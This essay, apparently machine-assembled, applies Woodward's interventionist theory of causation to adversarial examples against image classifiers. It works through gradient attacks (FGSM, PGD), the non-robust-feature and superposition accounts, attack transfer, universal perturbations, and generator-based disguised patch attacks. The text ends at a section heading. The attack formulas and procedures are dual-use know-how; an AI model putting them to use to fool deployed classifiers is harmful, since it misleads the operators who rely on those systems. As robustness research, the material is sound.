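# What makes a discovered model flaw generalizable and actionable for developers

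## Adversarial examples and the interventionist account of causes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, programs that assign a picture a label from a fixed list. The alteration may be a change to thousands of pixels that is too faint for a viewer to notice, or an object or pattern in plain sight. A developer who receives an adversarial example has to work out what the failure on that one input shows about the model and what should change.

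The answers to both questions depend on what caused the failure. The philosopher James Woodward's account of causes suits these questions well because it ties causes to what one could change.

### What one failure establishes

A classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers that record how bright each colour is at each point. It uses a long series of arithmetic operations to compute one score per label, then usually converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Engineers call each of these numbers the model's confidence in that label, and the label with the highest confidence is the prediction. Confidence is only an output of this arithmetic, so a wrong label can have a confidence of 0.97. To train the model, developers assemble a large set of correctly labelled pictures, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until most predictions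 match the labels, without anyone writing rules for telling a cat from a dog.

Suppose a warehouse uses a classifier to label photographs of parcels as either "intact" or "damaged". For one undamaged parcel, the model outputs "intact" with confidence 0.95. A tester then edits the photograph to add a strip of dark tape across one corner, and the model outputs "damaged" with confidence 0.91.

So far the tester knows only that this input fails. The developer could add the edited photograph to the training set with its correct label, and the model might well get that photograph right, but nobody would have reason to expect any change for the next parcel. Suppose the tester then edits fifty more photographs of sound parcels in the same way, and forty flip to "damaged". The finding now covers a kind of input, and the developer can estimate how many taped parcels the warehouse will misroute, but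 the reason for the failures is still unknown. The strip is dark, has straight edges, covers a corner, and hides part of the address. If the darkness is responsible, shadows will probably cause the same error, and the developer should collect training photographs taken in poor light. If the hidden corner is responsible, tape across the middle of a parcel is harmless, and a second camera angle might be enough. To choose between those repairs, the developer needs a claim of the form "these inputs fail because of this property".

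### Variables, interventions and background circumstances

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, holds that explanatory relationships are ones that people could in principle use for manipulation and control. Such a relationship describes how one thing would change if another were changed. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the example of a car that accelerated because Mary pressed the gas pedal, which they count as a real but shallow explanation.

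Stating this precisely requires variables, which are properties that can take at least two values. For example, X could be how far down the pedal is, and Y could be the car's acceleration. Woodward adds that it must make sense for the same individual to change from one value to another. He doubts that a variable with the values trout, kitten and raven meets this condition, since nobody has a coherent idea of turning a raven into a kitten. Pictures of animals avoid this problem because a tester can replace the picture of the raven with a picture of the kitten. The individual that changes is then the classifier, whose input is different after the replacement.

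A causal generalization links the variables through an equation, Y = G(X), where G is a rule that assigns a value of Y to each value of X. The same equation could describe a mere correlation, and Woodward's stock illustration of the difference is a barometer. Falling air pressure both lowers the reading and brings on the storm, so low readings reliably accompany storms. If someone chose "high" or "low" with a random number generator and nailed the dial in that position, storms would come and go as before. The reading predicts the storm, but nobody can control the storm by changing the reading, and for Woodward that is why the reading does not explain it.

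Nailing the dial at random is an intervention, meaning a change to one variable that affects the outcome, if at all, only through that variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions for an intervention, from Woodward's work with Hitchcock. Here, I stands for whatever makes the change, such as Mary's foot.

1. I alone sets the value of X. A cruise control that goes on moving the pedal by itself would break this condition.
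2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. A gadget that pushes the pedal and releases the handbrake in one movement fails here. So does a drug trial in which patients recover because they know they are receiving treatment.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. If Mary presses the pedal whenever the road starts to drop, the slope lies behind both the pressing and part of the acceleration.
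4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from those on the path that runs from I through X to Y. The gear and the load must stay the same. The flow of fuel may change, because that is how the pedal works.

None of the conditions mentions people. A bottle that rolls off the passenger seat and lands on the pedal can meet all four.

Pressing the pedal does nothing if the tank is empty or the car is out of gear. Conditions of this sort, which the generalization does not mention, are its background circumstances. Some of them matter a great deal and others, like the colour of the seats, do not matter at all. Because an effect can depend on them, the encyclopedia entry defines the effect of a change in X relative to a set of circumstances B, as the difference

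Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B)

where "do x" means that an intervention has set X to the value x. An earlier version of the *Causation and Manipulability* entry spells out the consequence for systems without chance: X is a cause of Y in circumstances B if and only if this difference is other than zero for at least one pair of values.

For the parcel, let X be whether the strip of tape is in the picture and let Y be the model's confidence in "damaged". Y was 0.05 without the tape and 0.91 with it, so the effect is 0.86, in circumstances that include this parcel, this lighting and this version of the model. Over many photographs, the tester can compare averages instead. The interventionist formulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* allows for this, since X counts as a cause of Y if an intervention on X would change either the value of Y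 or the probabilities of its values.

### The minimal condition for a causal explanation

Someone who knows how acceleration depends on pedal position can say how the car would have behaved if Mary had pressed the pedal half as far, or not at all. Woodward calls questions about such alternatives what-if-things-had-been-different questions, or what-if questions for short, and treats the ability to answer them as the distinguishing feature of an explanation.

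The minimum an explanation must provide follows from this. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) reproduces the definition from Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. To explain why Y has the value y, one gives a generalization G and states that the cause X has the value x. These two statements are minimally explanatory if both are at least approximately true, if G gives y when an intervention sets X to x, and if some intervention would change X to another value x′ for which G correctly gives a different outcome y′. Mary's case meets this definition because the pedal was down, the car sped up, and the car would not have sped up if something had held the pedal up.

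This condition is easy to meet, since a single intervention is enough and it need only work in the actual circumstances. Every adversarial example made from a correctly classified original meets it. Let X have two values, "original photograph" and "edited photograph", and let G assign "intact" to the first and "damaged" to the second. G is true, the actual value of X was "edited photograph", and restoring the original would change the output. The failure therefore has a causal explanation in Woodward's minimal sense, but that explanation doesn't help the developer, because G covers only one parcel.

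Hitchcock and Woodward noticed a related way of passing too easily. Galileo's law relates the height h from which an object falls to the time t it takes: h = at², with a constant a. They construct a rival,

h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = at²

in which the long product is zero whenever h is one of the listed heights h₀ to hₙ. At those heights the rival agrees with Galileo, and everywhere else it gives the wrong time. Take an object that fell from h₀. The rival gives the right time for that fall, and would again give the right time if someone dropped the object from h₁, so on the letter of the minimal condition it explains. Hitchcock and Woodward refuse to call it explanatory at all. They suggest that a generalization should hold under all interventions that move the cause to new values within some neighbourhood of the actual one. A file of successful attacks has the same weakness as the rival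 law when nobody has tried the inputs that lie between them.

White and d'Avila Garcez make a similar objection to the common machine learning practice of explaining a decision by giving one nearby case that would have gone the other way. In their example, a bank's model turns down Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, and he learns that $35,000 would have been enough. He still does not know whether a smaller raise would make no difference at all, or whether $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. An adversarial example leaves a developer in much the same position, knowing one change that flips the output but not how other changes would affect it.

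Their remedy is to supply an equation as well as the case. Their method, CLEAR, fits an equation to a model's behaviour near one input and then checks it against the model. In a test on census records, a neural network gave one person a probability of 0.26 of earning more than $50,000. When the researchers changed that person's record to "married", the output rose to 0.57, while the equation had predicted 0.61. The error of 0.04 quantifies how "approximately true" the equation is for this change. The equation describes what changes the network's output and is not evidence of how marriage affects income.

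The minimal condition is therefore not enough to distinguish a flaw worth a developer's time from a curiosity. That requires further standards, mainly stability (whether the generalization still holds when circumstances change) and proportionality (whether it describes the cause in the right amount of detail).

### Why exceptions do not disqualify a generalization

The deductive-nomological model, an older view that Carl Hempel defended in the mid-twentieth century, has a much stricter standard for explanation. On this view, to explain an event is to deduce it from a law of nature and the facts of the case, which shows that the event was to be expected. Laws are usually understood to have no exceptions, so a tester who finds that tape fools the classifier forty times in fifty has no law and can't explain the errors by this standard.

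A counterexample from the philosopher Wesley Salmon did lasting damage to this model. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant. John Jones is a man who regularly takes birth control pills. Therefore John Jones fails to get pregnant. The general premise is true without exception and the deduction is valid, but the pills don't explain why he fails to get pregnant. In *Explanation*, an introductory chapter on the subject, Woodward notes that an experiment would expose the problem, because varying whether men take the pills would not change their pregnancy rate. No intervention on pill-taking changes the outcome, so the argument fails the minimal condition.

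The argument about Jones lacks dependence, which universality cannot supply. If explanation rests on dependence, a generalization can explain even if it has exceptions. Woodward's chapter cites Mendel's law of segregation, the rule that the two copies of a gene separate when an organism forms reproductive cells. Biologists still use the law in models of evolution despite known exceptions such as meiotic drive, in which one copy is passed on more than half the time. Hitchcock and Woodward go further and allow that there may be systems in which the cause has the value in question and the effect does not follow.

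The ten taped parcels that the model still labelled "intact" therefore do not rule out the tape as the explanation of the forty errors. The tester should check that removing the strip from those forty photographs restores the right label. The ten exceptions presumably differ from the rest in some background circumstance, and finding it would be useful. But Woodward (1997) argues in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that one can explain within the domain where a generalization holds even when nobody can yet describe the conditions under which it fails. He defends this by noting that physicists explain things with Coulomb's law of electrical force, even though it breaks down at distances small enough for quantum effects to matter.

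### Why models suit this account

Experimenters can rarely make a clean intervention and see what happens both with and without it. Doctors running a drug trial can't both treat a patient and withhold treatment from the same patient, so they compare two groups and rely on random assignment to make the groups alike. With a classifier, the tester can run the same photograph without the tape, then with it, then without it again, on exactly the same weights. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing causal claims about the inside of neural networks, treats a small network as a deterministic causal model, in which a given input and intervention always produce the same output and chance enters only when someone samples the inputs or interventions. Many language models choose their words partly at random, but a tester can fix the random numbers or compare frequencies over many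 runs.

Other researchers have noticed that interventionism suits the study of models. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, from 2018, equates explaining a network's decision with asking which changes to the input would change the output and which would not. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) apply interventionism to a network's internal components, which researchers can alter piece by piece to learn what each contributes.

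A network counts as a causal model, however, only after someone has divided it into variables and specified what it means to intervene on them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes this point about computational models in general. Pixels are an easy choice of variables. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side consists of 150,528 numbers, and a tester can set each one exactly. But none of those numbers represents tape, so to add a strip of tape the tester has to overwrite several thousand pixels, which also darkens a region, adds straight edges and hides a corner. If the claim under test is that darkness causes the error, this edit violates the second condition on interventions, because it may affect the output through the edges or the missing corner. The tester would do better to darken the same region while leaving its edges and contents visible, an experiment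 that is easy to run with exact control over the input but that someone still has to devise.

### The charge of circularity

The oldest complaint against accounts of this type is that they are circular. They explain causation in terms of interventions, but an intervention is itself a cause. It must cause a change in X, and it must not cause a change in Y except through X. These accounts therefore can't define causation in non-causal terms.

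Woodward accepts that the definition does not reduce causation to anything else, and he does not want it to. He replies that the circularity is not vicious, because establishing that something is an intervention on X requires knowing what set X and the state of the other causes of Y, not whether X causes Y. If it did require knowing whether X causes Y, experiments would be pointless, since one would need the result before designing the test. The definition includes the words "if at all" to leave open whether Y changes. The encyclopedia entry adds that the account has enough content to conflict with its rivals. The account implies that a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause the plant's death, whereas theories that require a physical process to carry energy or momentum from cause to effect deny this.

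Strandin (2020) rejects this reply in *Taking Control*, arguing that Woodward's analysis is viciously circular and cannot serve as an explicit, inductive or implicit definition of causation. But Strandin keeps part of the theory, a sufficient condition for causation that supports sound inferences from what happens under an intervention. This is the part that matters to developers. If Strandin is right, philosophers lose an account of what "cause" means, but the test with the tape is unaffected.

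The dispute still matters to the developer in one respect, because Woodward admits that testing some causal claims requires assuming others. In medicine those assumptions can be hard to justify, since patients differ in many ways that affect recovery. They are easy to check for a classifier, because the weights stay fixed between two runs, the code is open to inspection, and the tester can subtract one image file from the other to see every number the edit changed. None of this requires knowing in advance whether the tape affects the label.

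## Pixel-level attacks and what they show about a model

When a tester adds a strip of tape to a photograph, subtracting the original file from the edited one leaves an image of the strip. A pixel-level attack optimizes the pixel values directly, and the same subtraction usually leaves faint static across the whole image. The tester then knows exactly how much each pixel changed but can't describe the change in words.

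### Computing the change

Developers train a classifier by lowering its loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label low confidence. For each weight, the training procedure calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts the weight accordingly. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and run the same calculation on the picture, finding for each input value how quickly the loss would change if that value alone rose slightly. A picture with 150,528 values gives 150,528 of these slopes, which together are called the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

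Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this gradient into an attack that takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y is its correct label, θ is the weights and L is the loss. The sign function replaces each slope with +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

The slopes are accurate only close to the picture where the attacker computed them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore favour a version with repeated steps, projected gradient descent:

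xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step α is smaller than ε, and the attacker recomputes the gradient at each new picture. The projection Π returns any value more than ε from the original to the limit. With a limit of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, four steps up bring a value to the limit, and a fifth has no effect. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

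Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) note in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, that taking repeated steps finds more effective attacks but needs more computation. Mądry and colleagues tested how much an attack depends on luck by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjecture that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better, which gives a tester some reason to take a failed attack seriously too.

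### What the size limit means

Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 1/255 is one level and 2/255 is two. Most viewers would not notice either change. The formulas above use an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the largest change to any single value. Other experiments limit the ℓ2 size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows large changes to a few values if the rest barely change. For a picture with 150,528 values, an ℓ2 limit of 3 allows a change of about 2/255 per value if the attacker spreads it evenly.

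Researchers use the limit instead of checking each picture to confirm that its label is still correct. Mądry and colleagues choose the set of allowed changes to capture visual similarity, and they leave better measures to future research. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues set a generous limit of 0.25, a quarter of the full pixel range, on the grounds that each pixel amounts to "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the digits easily.

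Any result also has to include the limit on how much each pixel could change. A model that fails at 2/255 has a worse problem than one that fails only at 8/255, and the statement "the model is vulnerable" doesn't distinguish between them.

### A linear example

Suppose the warehouse's classifier is linear. It multiplies each of the 150,528 values by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "damaged" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. An attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by 2/255 and lowers each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every one of these changes pushes the score up, so it rises by

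150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18

If the attacker tosses a coin for each value instead, most of the contributions cancel. A sum of n random signs typically has a size of about √n, and the square root of 150,528 is about 388, so the typical shift is

388 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.003

Both patterns change every value by the same amount, but the aligned one moves the score 388 times as far. The one-step attack finds the aligned pattern exactly, because the slopes of a linear score are its weights.

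The model gave the parcel from the earlier example a 0.95 probability of being "intact", which is a score of −2.94 under the usual conversion. A change of 2/255 per value raises the score only to −1.76, so the label stays "intact". A change of 5/255 is just enough to flip it. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives the change per value that exactly reverses a score s as 2|s| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Here that is about 10/255, which turns "intact" at 0.95 into "damaged" at 0.95.

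Goodfellow and colleagues used this attack on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They also printed the pattern of signs that caused the errors, and a person looking at it would not guess that it had anything to do with 3s and 7s.

Let X be the distance that each pixel value moves along the aligned pattern, and let Y be the score. Then Y = s + 150.5X, where s is the score of the unaltered picture. This generalization is invariant in Woodward's sense, meaning that it continues to hold when someone intervenes on X. If a tester sets X to 1/255, the score rises by 0.59. At 4/255 it rises by 2.36, and if X is negative it falls. Testers can therefore use the equation to answer what-if questions over a continuous range of X. It also holds for every photograph, because the shift depends on the model's weights and not on what the picture contains.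 It fails only where pixel values reach black or white and can't move further.

The developer therefore has a true and invariant generalization about the model. But its cause variable is a list of 150,528 signs, which nobody could detect by looking at a parcel.

The example exaggerates the effect of image size. Doubling the number of pixels doubles the shift only because the weights stay at 0.001, and engineers usually give a network smaller starting weights when it has more inputs. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019) proves that, for many standard designs at the start of training, the sum of the absolute slopes grows as the square root of the number of inputs, so a picture with four times as many pixels is twice as exposed. In the paper's experiments, exposure still depended on image size after training.

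Real networks are also not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. If the argument is right, a picture and its attacked version should usually lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the line between them crosses more region boundaries than a line in a random direction does. That is strong evidence against the original explanation. It is weaker evidence against the claim a developer needs, because a score can still rise steadily along a line that crosses many boundaries. When Goodfellow and colleagues traced the scores for one digit along such a line, the network gave the wrong label over a wide range of ε. A tester can run the same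 check on any network without assuming that it is linear.

### Predictive features that people cannot perceive

The arithmetic explains how thousands of tiny changes add up, but not why training produces weights that respond to them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the weights respond to such patterns because the patterns do predict the label.

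They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to a picture, such as how furry it looks. With two labels, coded y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that f tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each picture. Useful features that fail the second condition are called non-robust. Ordinary training favors useful features whether or not they are robust.

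To test this, they built new training sets from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For the robust set, they started with a network that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels. For each photograph x, they picked another photograph at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer gave nearly the same values as it gave for x. They added the adjusted photograph to the set with x's label. Each image in the set therefore has the features of x that the robust network uses, while the rest comes from a photograph chosen without regard to the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each set with ordinary training and tested them on real photographs, with ℓ2 limits on the attacks.

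| Training set (ordinary training) | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack of size 0.25 | Accuracy, attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing the training pictures while keeping the training method fixed produced a network with some resistance to attack. This supports the claim that the data are one cause of the vulnerability.

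In another experiment, they took each photograph, picked a wrong label t, changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network output t, and then labelled it t. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat". When the wrong labels were chosen at random, a new network trained on this set still scored 63.3% on real, correctly labelled photographs from CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on a set of larger photographs from nine groups of animals.

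A harder variant gave every class the next label in the list, so the visible content of each picture consistently matched the wrong label. A network that learned only the visible content would get almost every real photograph wrong. The networks scored 43.7% and 64.4%, so most of what they had learned about the correct labels must have come from the small changes.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that classifiers use predictive features that people cannot perceive, and that adversarial examples arise when an attacker reverses those features. If so, a developer cannot treat a model's sensitivity to these attacks as a simple malfunction, because the same features help the model label ordinary photographs correctly.

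### Objections to the feature account

An attack that pushes a dog towards "cat" may add a faint but visibly catlike trace, which would be a less surprising source of some of the accuracy. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimates that such traces account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy on the randomly relabelled pictures. This objection applies less to the variant with shifted labels, because any faint catlike trace there competes with a whole visible dog that carries the same label.

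Another reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, treats the result as distillation, in which a new network copies an old one by training on its outputs. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the effect appears even when the two networks have different designs, so the new network cannot be copying weights. They added that if it is copying features, this is what they had claimed.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presents the most instructive objection, a new attack designed to fool one network and leave others unaffected. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks on the same data. Each step of the attack lowers both the attacked network's loss for the wrong label and the ten other networks' average loss for the correct label. The attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, almost as often as the standard attack (99.6%), but it made a newly trained network predict the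 same wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack.

Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these pictures. The new network scored 2.5% on the correct labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learned only the visible content. These adversarial examples carry no feature that helps classify real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result and replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features.

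Nakkiran also gives a case in which the data contain no fragile features. The task is to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and a wrong label on one picture in ten. A classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 on this task. But when Nakkiran trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 made it fail on almost every test picture. Stopping the training early produced a robust classifier.

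Nakkiran's results show that two failures can look the same to a developer but have different causes. Both attacks stay within the same limit on pixel changes, nearly always fool the same network, and leave what looks like static in the picture. A failure caused by a predictive feature in the data will probably recur in the next model trained on that data, whereas a second training run may remove one that is a quirk of a single network. The developer can easily find out which it is by training another network and testing it on the same altered pictures.

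*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. Ilyas and colleagues had measured usefulness only in supervised learning, where a network trains on labelled pictures. Li and colleagues added three methods that train without labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal numbers and compared its accuracy with the same method's accuracy on natural photographs. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, robust features retained 79.1% of that accuracy and non-robust features retained 30.7%.

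They describe non-robust features as shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also used a stronger suite of attacks on networks trained on the robust set, and accuracy fell to about 12% at a perturbation size of 4/255, which suggests that the data are not the only cause of the vulnerability. The relabelling experiment still holds for supervised classifiers, but a developer who changes the training method should not assume that the new model will have the old one's non-robust features.

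### Superposition

A more recent account, unlike the earlier ones, describes what happens inside the network when an attack succeeds. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, and researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A space with 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has to distinguish 1,000 labels using 512 numbers. It can do this through superposition, which means representing more features than dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly.

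The overlap has a cost. If feature j has strength aⱼ and direction vⱼ, reading it off gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features and measures interference. An ordinary picture activates few features, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many at once. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with "damaged" by 0.05, and the attack raises each of them by 0.1, the reading for "damaged" rises by 0.5. This is the arithmetic of the linear example again, now inside the network.

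In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used a toy network to test whether superposition makes models vulnerable to adversarial examples. The network compresses 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructs them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was zero, since rarely active features interfere less when they share units. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

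Changing how often features are zero is an imperfect way to control superposition, because it also changes the inputs under attack, which could itself affect vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this and argue that it should push the result the other way. They could not control superposition in a real ResNet-18, and could show only that more robust versions scored lower on an indirect measure of it. That is evidence that robustness affects superposition, but the explanation requires superposition to affect robustness.

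Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to the missing intervention by changing the width of a layer. In a small artificial task, they derived the most damaging input change from the overlaps between features and compared it with the one projected gradient descent found. The two had a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

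Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer near the end of image classifiers. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between classes predicted which other classes an attack would disturb, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, although some attacks still succeeded. Accuracy was only 58.7% at two dimensions, compared with 89.3% at ten, but the amount of overlap followed the same trend in another type of network that kept its accuracy better. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

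*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this account with non-robust features. Elimadi gave the same kind of toy network 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, which stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 faint features at every setting tested, including two at which ordinary training dropped none. With fewer features to store, the network needed less superposition. The experiment's design partly built in this result, since the strong features were 30 times as large and a change of limited size will overwhelm the faint ones first. Elimadi did not test real classifiers. On present evidence, superposition is an established cause of adversarial examples in small models and a plausible contributor in large ones.

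### Regularities larger than one image

Attack transfer, in which an attack made against one model also works on another, was an early sign that these failures are not specific to a single network. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images to fool one network, then gave the same images to a much simpler linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Averaging the outputs of several networks does not help much. A group of twelve networks had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole group and 87.9% when it targeted only one member.

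Transfer requires a cause that the models share, and several experiments vary what they share. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label pictures made with one network. That network's attacks transferred most often to the designs that learned most from those pictures, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared features. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between different designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

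Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlations in their artificial data. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently and 5% of attacks transferred. With strong correlations across all classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. All three results suggest that transfer depends on shared training conditions rather than on the weights of any one network. Transfer also lets an attacker who can't see a model's weights build a substitute and develop attacks on that, as Liu and colleagues describe.

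A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern v that changes the model's label for most pictures x, so that f(x + v) ≠ f(x), where f(x) is the label the model outputs. An attacker may need many pictures to compute v, but can then add it to a new picture without further calculation. The linear example shows why such patterns are possible, since one pattern of signs raised the score of every photograph by 1.18. In a deep network, the gradient differs from picture to picture, so a single pattern is not guaranteed to work on most pictures. When one does, it reveals a regularity in how the model responds to different pictures.

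Among pixel-level attacks, a universal perturbation gives the strongest support for a causal claim. A tester can add the same pattern to fifty photographs, count the errors, then halve the pattern's strength and count again. An attack computed separately for each picture supports only the weaker claim that some harmful change exists for each one.

### What a pixel-level failure supports

If an attack succeeds on many pictures, the developer can say what share of pictures of this kind the model can be made to mislabel by changing each value by at most ε. This measure of sensitivity to small changes is precise enough to compare two models at the same ε, or to decide whether the warehouse should accept image files from strangers.

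The claim does not give the error rate in ordinary use. In the linear example, the parcel's score was 2.94 below the threshold, almost a thousand times the typical shift from random changes of 2/255. Camera noise of that size would almost never push the score over the threshold, so someone has to choose the pixel changes deliberately.

The failure also doesn't support a claim about tape, shadows or any other object or condition that a person could name, because the size limit is meant to keep all of those unchanged. Testing whether tape matters requires comparing a picture with tape to the same picture without it, and the attack doesn't provide that comparison because it neither adds nor removes tape. The static may have raised the same internal feature that tape raises, or many unrelated ones.

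## Feature-level attacks and what they show about a model

The strip of tape is a feature-level attack because it changes something a person can recognize and describe. But the tester thought of tape before trying it, and such tests only find weaknesses that somebody already suspects. Using a gradient to search can reveal unsuspected weaknesses, but in a pixel-level attack the result is a pattern nobody can describe. Developers would like a search that uses the gradient and still produces a recognizable feature.

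*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) develops such a search for image classifiers. The idea came from the ringlet butterfly, whose wings have eye-like spots that startle predators. The spots work on different predators, from different angles and against different backgrounds, and anyone who sees them can describe them.

### Searching inside an image generator

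An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. It works in stages, and each stage passes a grid of internal values to the next, which adds finer detail. Changing some of these values changes a shape, colour or texture in the finished picture. An attacker who adjusts them instead of the pixels can still use gradients, but will mostly get the sorts of shapes and textures that occur in real pictures.

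Casper and colleagues used a generator called BigGAN and attacked ResNet50, a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their most successful version works like this:

1. The generator produces a picture, with an adjustment δ added to its internal values.
2. A program distorts the picture at random, for example by blurring, rotating or recolouring it, and inserts it as a square patch at a random position in a photograph. The patch covers a sixteenth of the photograph.
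3. The classifier labels the result.
4. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ and adjusts δ to lower the loss.
5. The program repeats these steps with new photographs, distortions and positions.

The experiments also included two variants. In a region attack, the generator produces the whole image, and the attacker replaces the internal values in one square of the grid. To make a generalized patch, the program starts from a region attack, finds the 10% of pixels that changed most, cuts out the irregular shape they form, and pastes it into photographs.

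### The loss formulas

The attack looks for the δ that minimizes

E[ L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y′) + R(A(x, δ, t, l)) ]

A is the procedure that makes the finished image from a photograph x, the adjustment δ, a distortion t and a position l. C is the classifier, and y′ is the wrong label the attacker wants. L is the negative logarithm of the classifier's confidence in y′, so it falls from about 6.0 at a confidence of 0.0024 to 0.7 at 0.5 and 0.03 at 0.97. R penalizes images that would be hard to interpret.

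E is the average over photographs, distortions and positions, none of which the attacker can choose. A patch that worked on only one photograph, or only in its top left corner, would have a high average loss, so the search moves away from it. The resulting patch has a similar effect on many photographs, like a universal perturbation. If the researchers draw x only from photographs of bees, they get a patch that works on photographs of bees.

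The penalty has four terms:

R(a) = λ₁·TV(a) + λ₂·F(D(P(a))) + λ₃·H(C′(P(a))) − λ₄·L(C′(P(a)), y′)

Here a is the finished image, P crops the patch from the image and resizes it, and the λ's weight the terms.

- TV is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a square of 64 × 64 pixels, a fine black-and-white chequerboard has 8,064 such differences, while a square that is black on the left and white on the right has 64. This term discourages static.
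- D is a discriminator, a network that learned to tell real photographs from generated ones. F is large when D classes the patch as generated, so this term favours realistic patches.
- H is the entropy of a second classifier's output. It is 0 when C′ puts all its confidence in one label and 6.9 when it spreads its confidence evenly over 1,000 labels. This term favours patches that look like some definite thing.
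- The last term has a minus sign, so the penalty falls as C′ becomes less confident that the patch shows y′.

Casper and colleagues call a patch "disguised" if it looks like something other than the target class, and the last three terms are meant to produce such patches. The disguise is intended to inform people rather than fool them. If an attack that targets "fly" produces a picture of a fly, the developer learns only that the classifier recognizes flies.

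None of the terms specifies what the patch should look like instead. One patch targeting "pufferfish" looked like a crane (the bird). The researchers concede that its colours and markings also resemble a pufferfish, and that this resemblance may be stronger when the patch is small. Someone therefore has to check the patches and discard any that are not really disguised.

### Testing the patches

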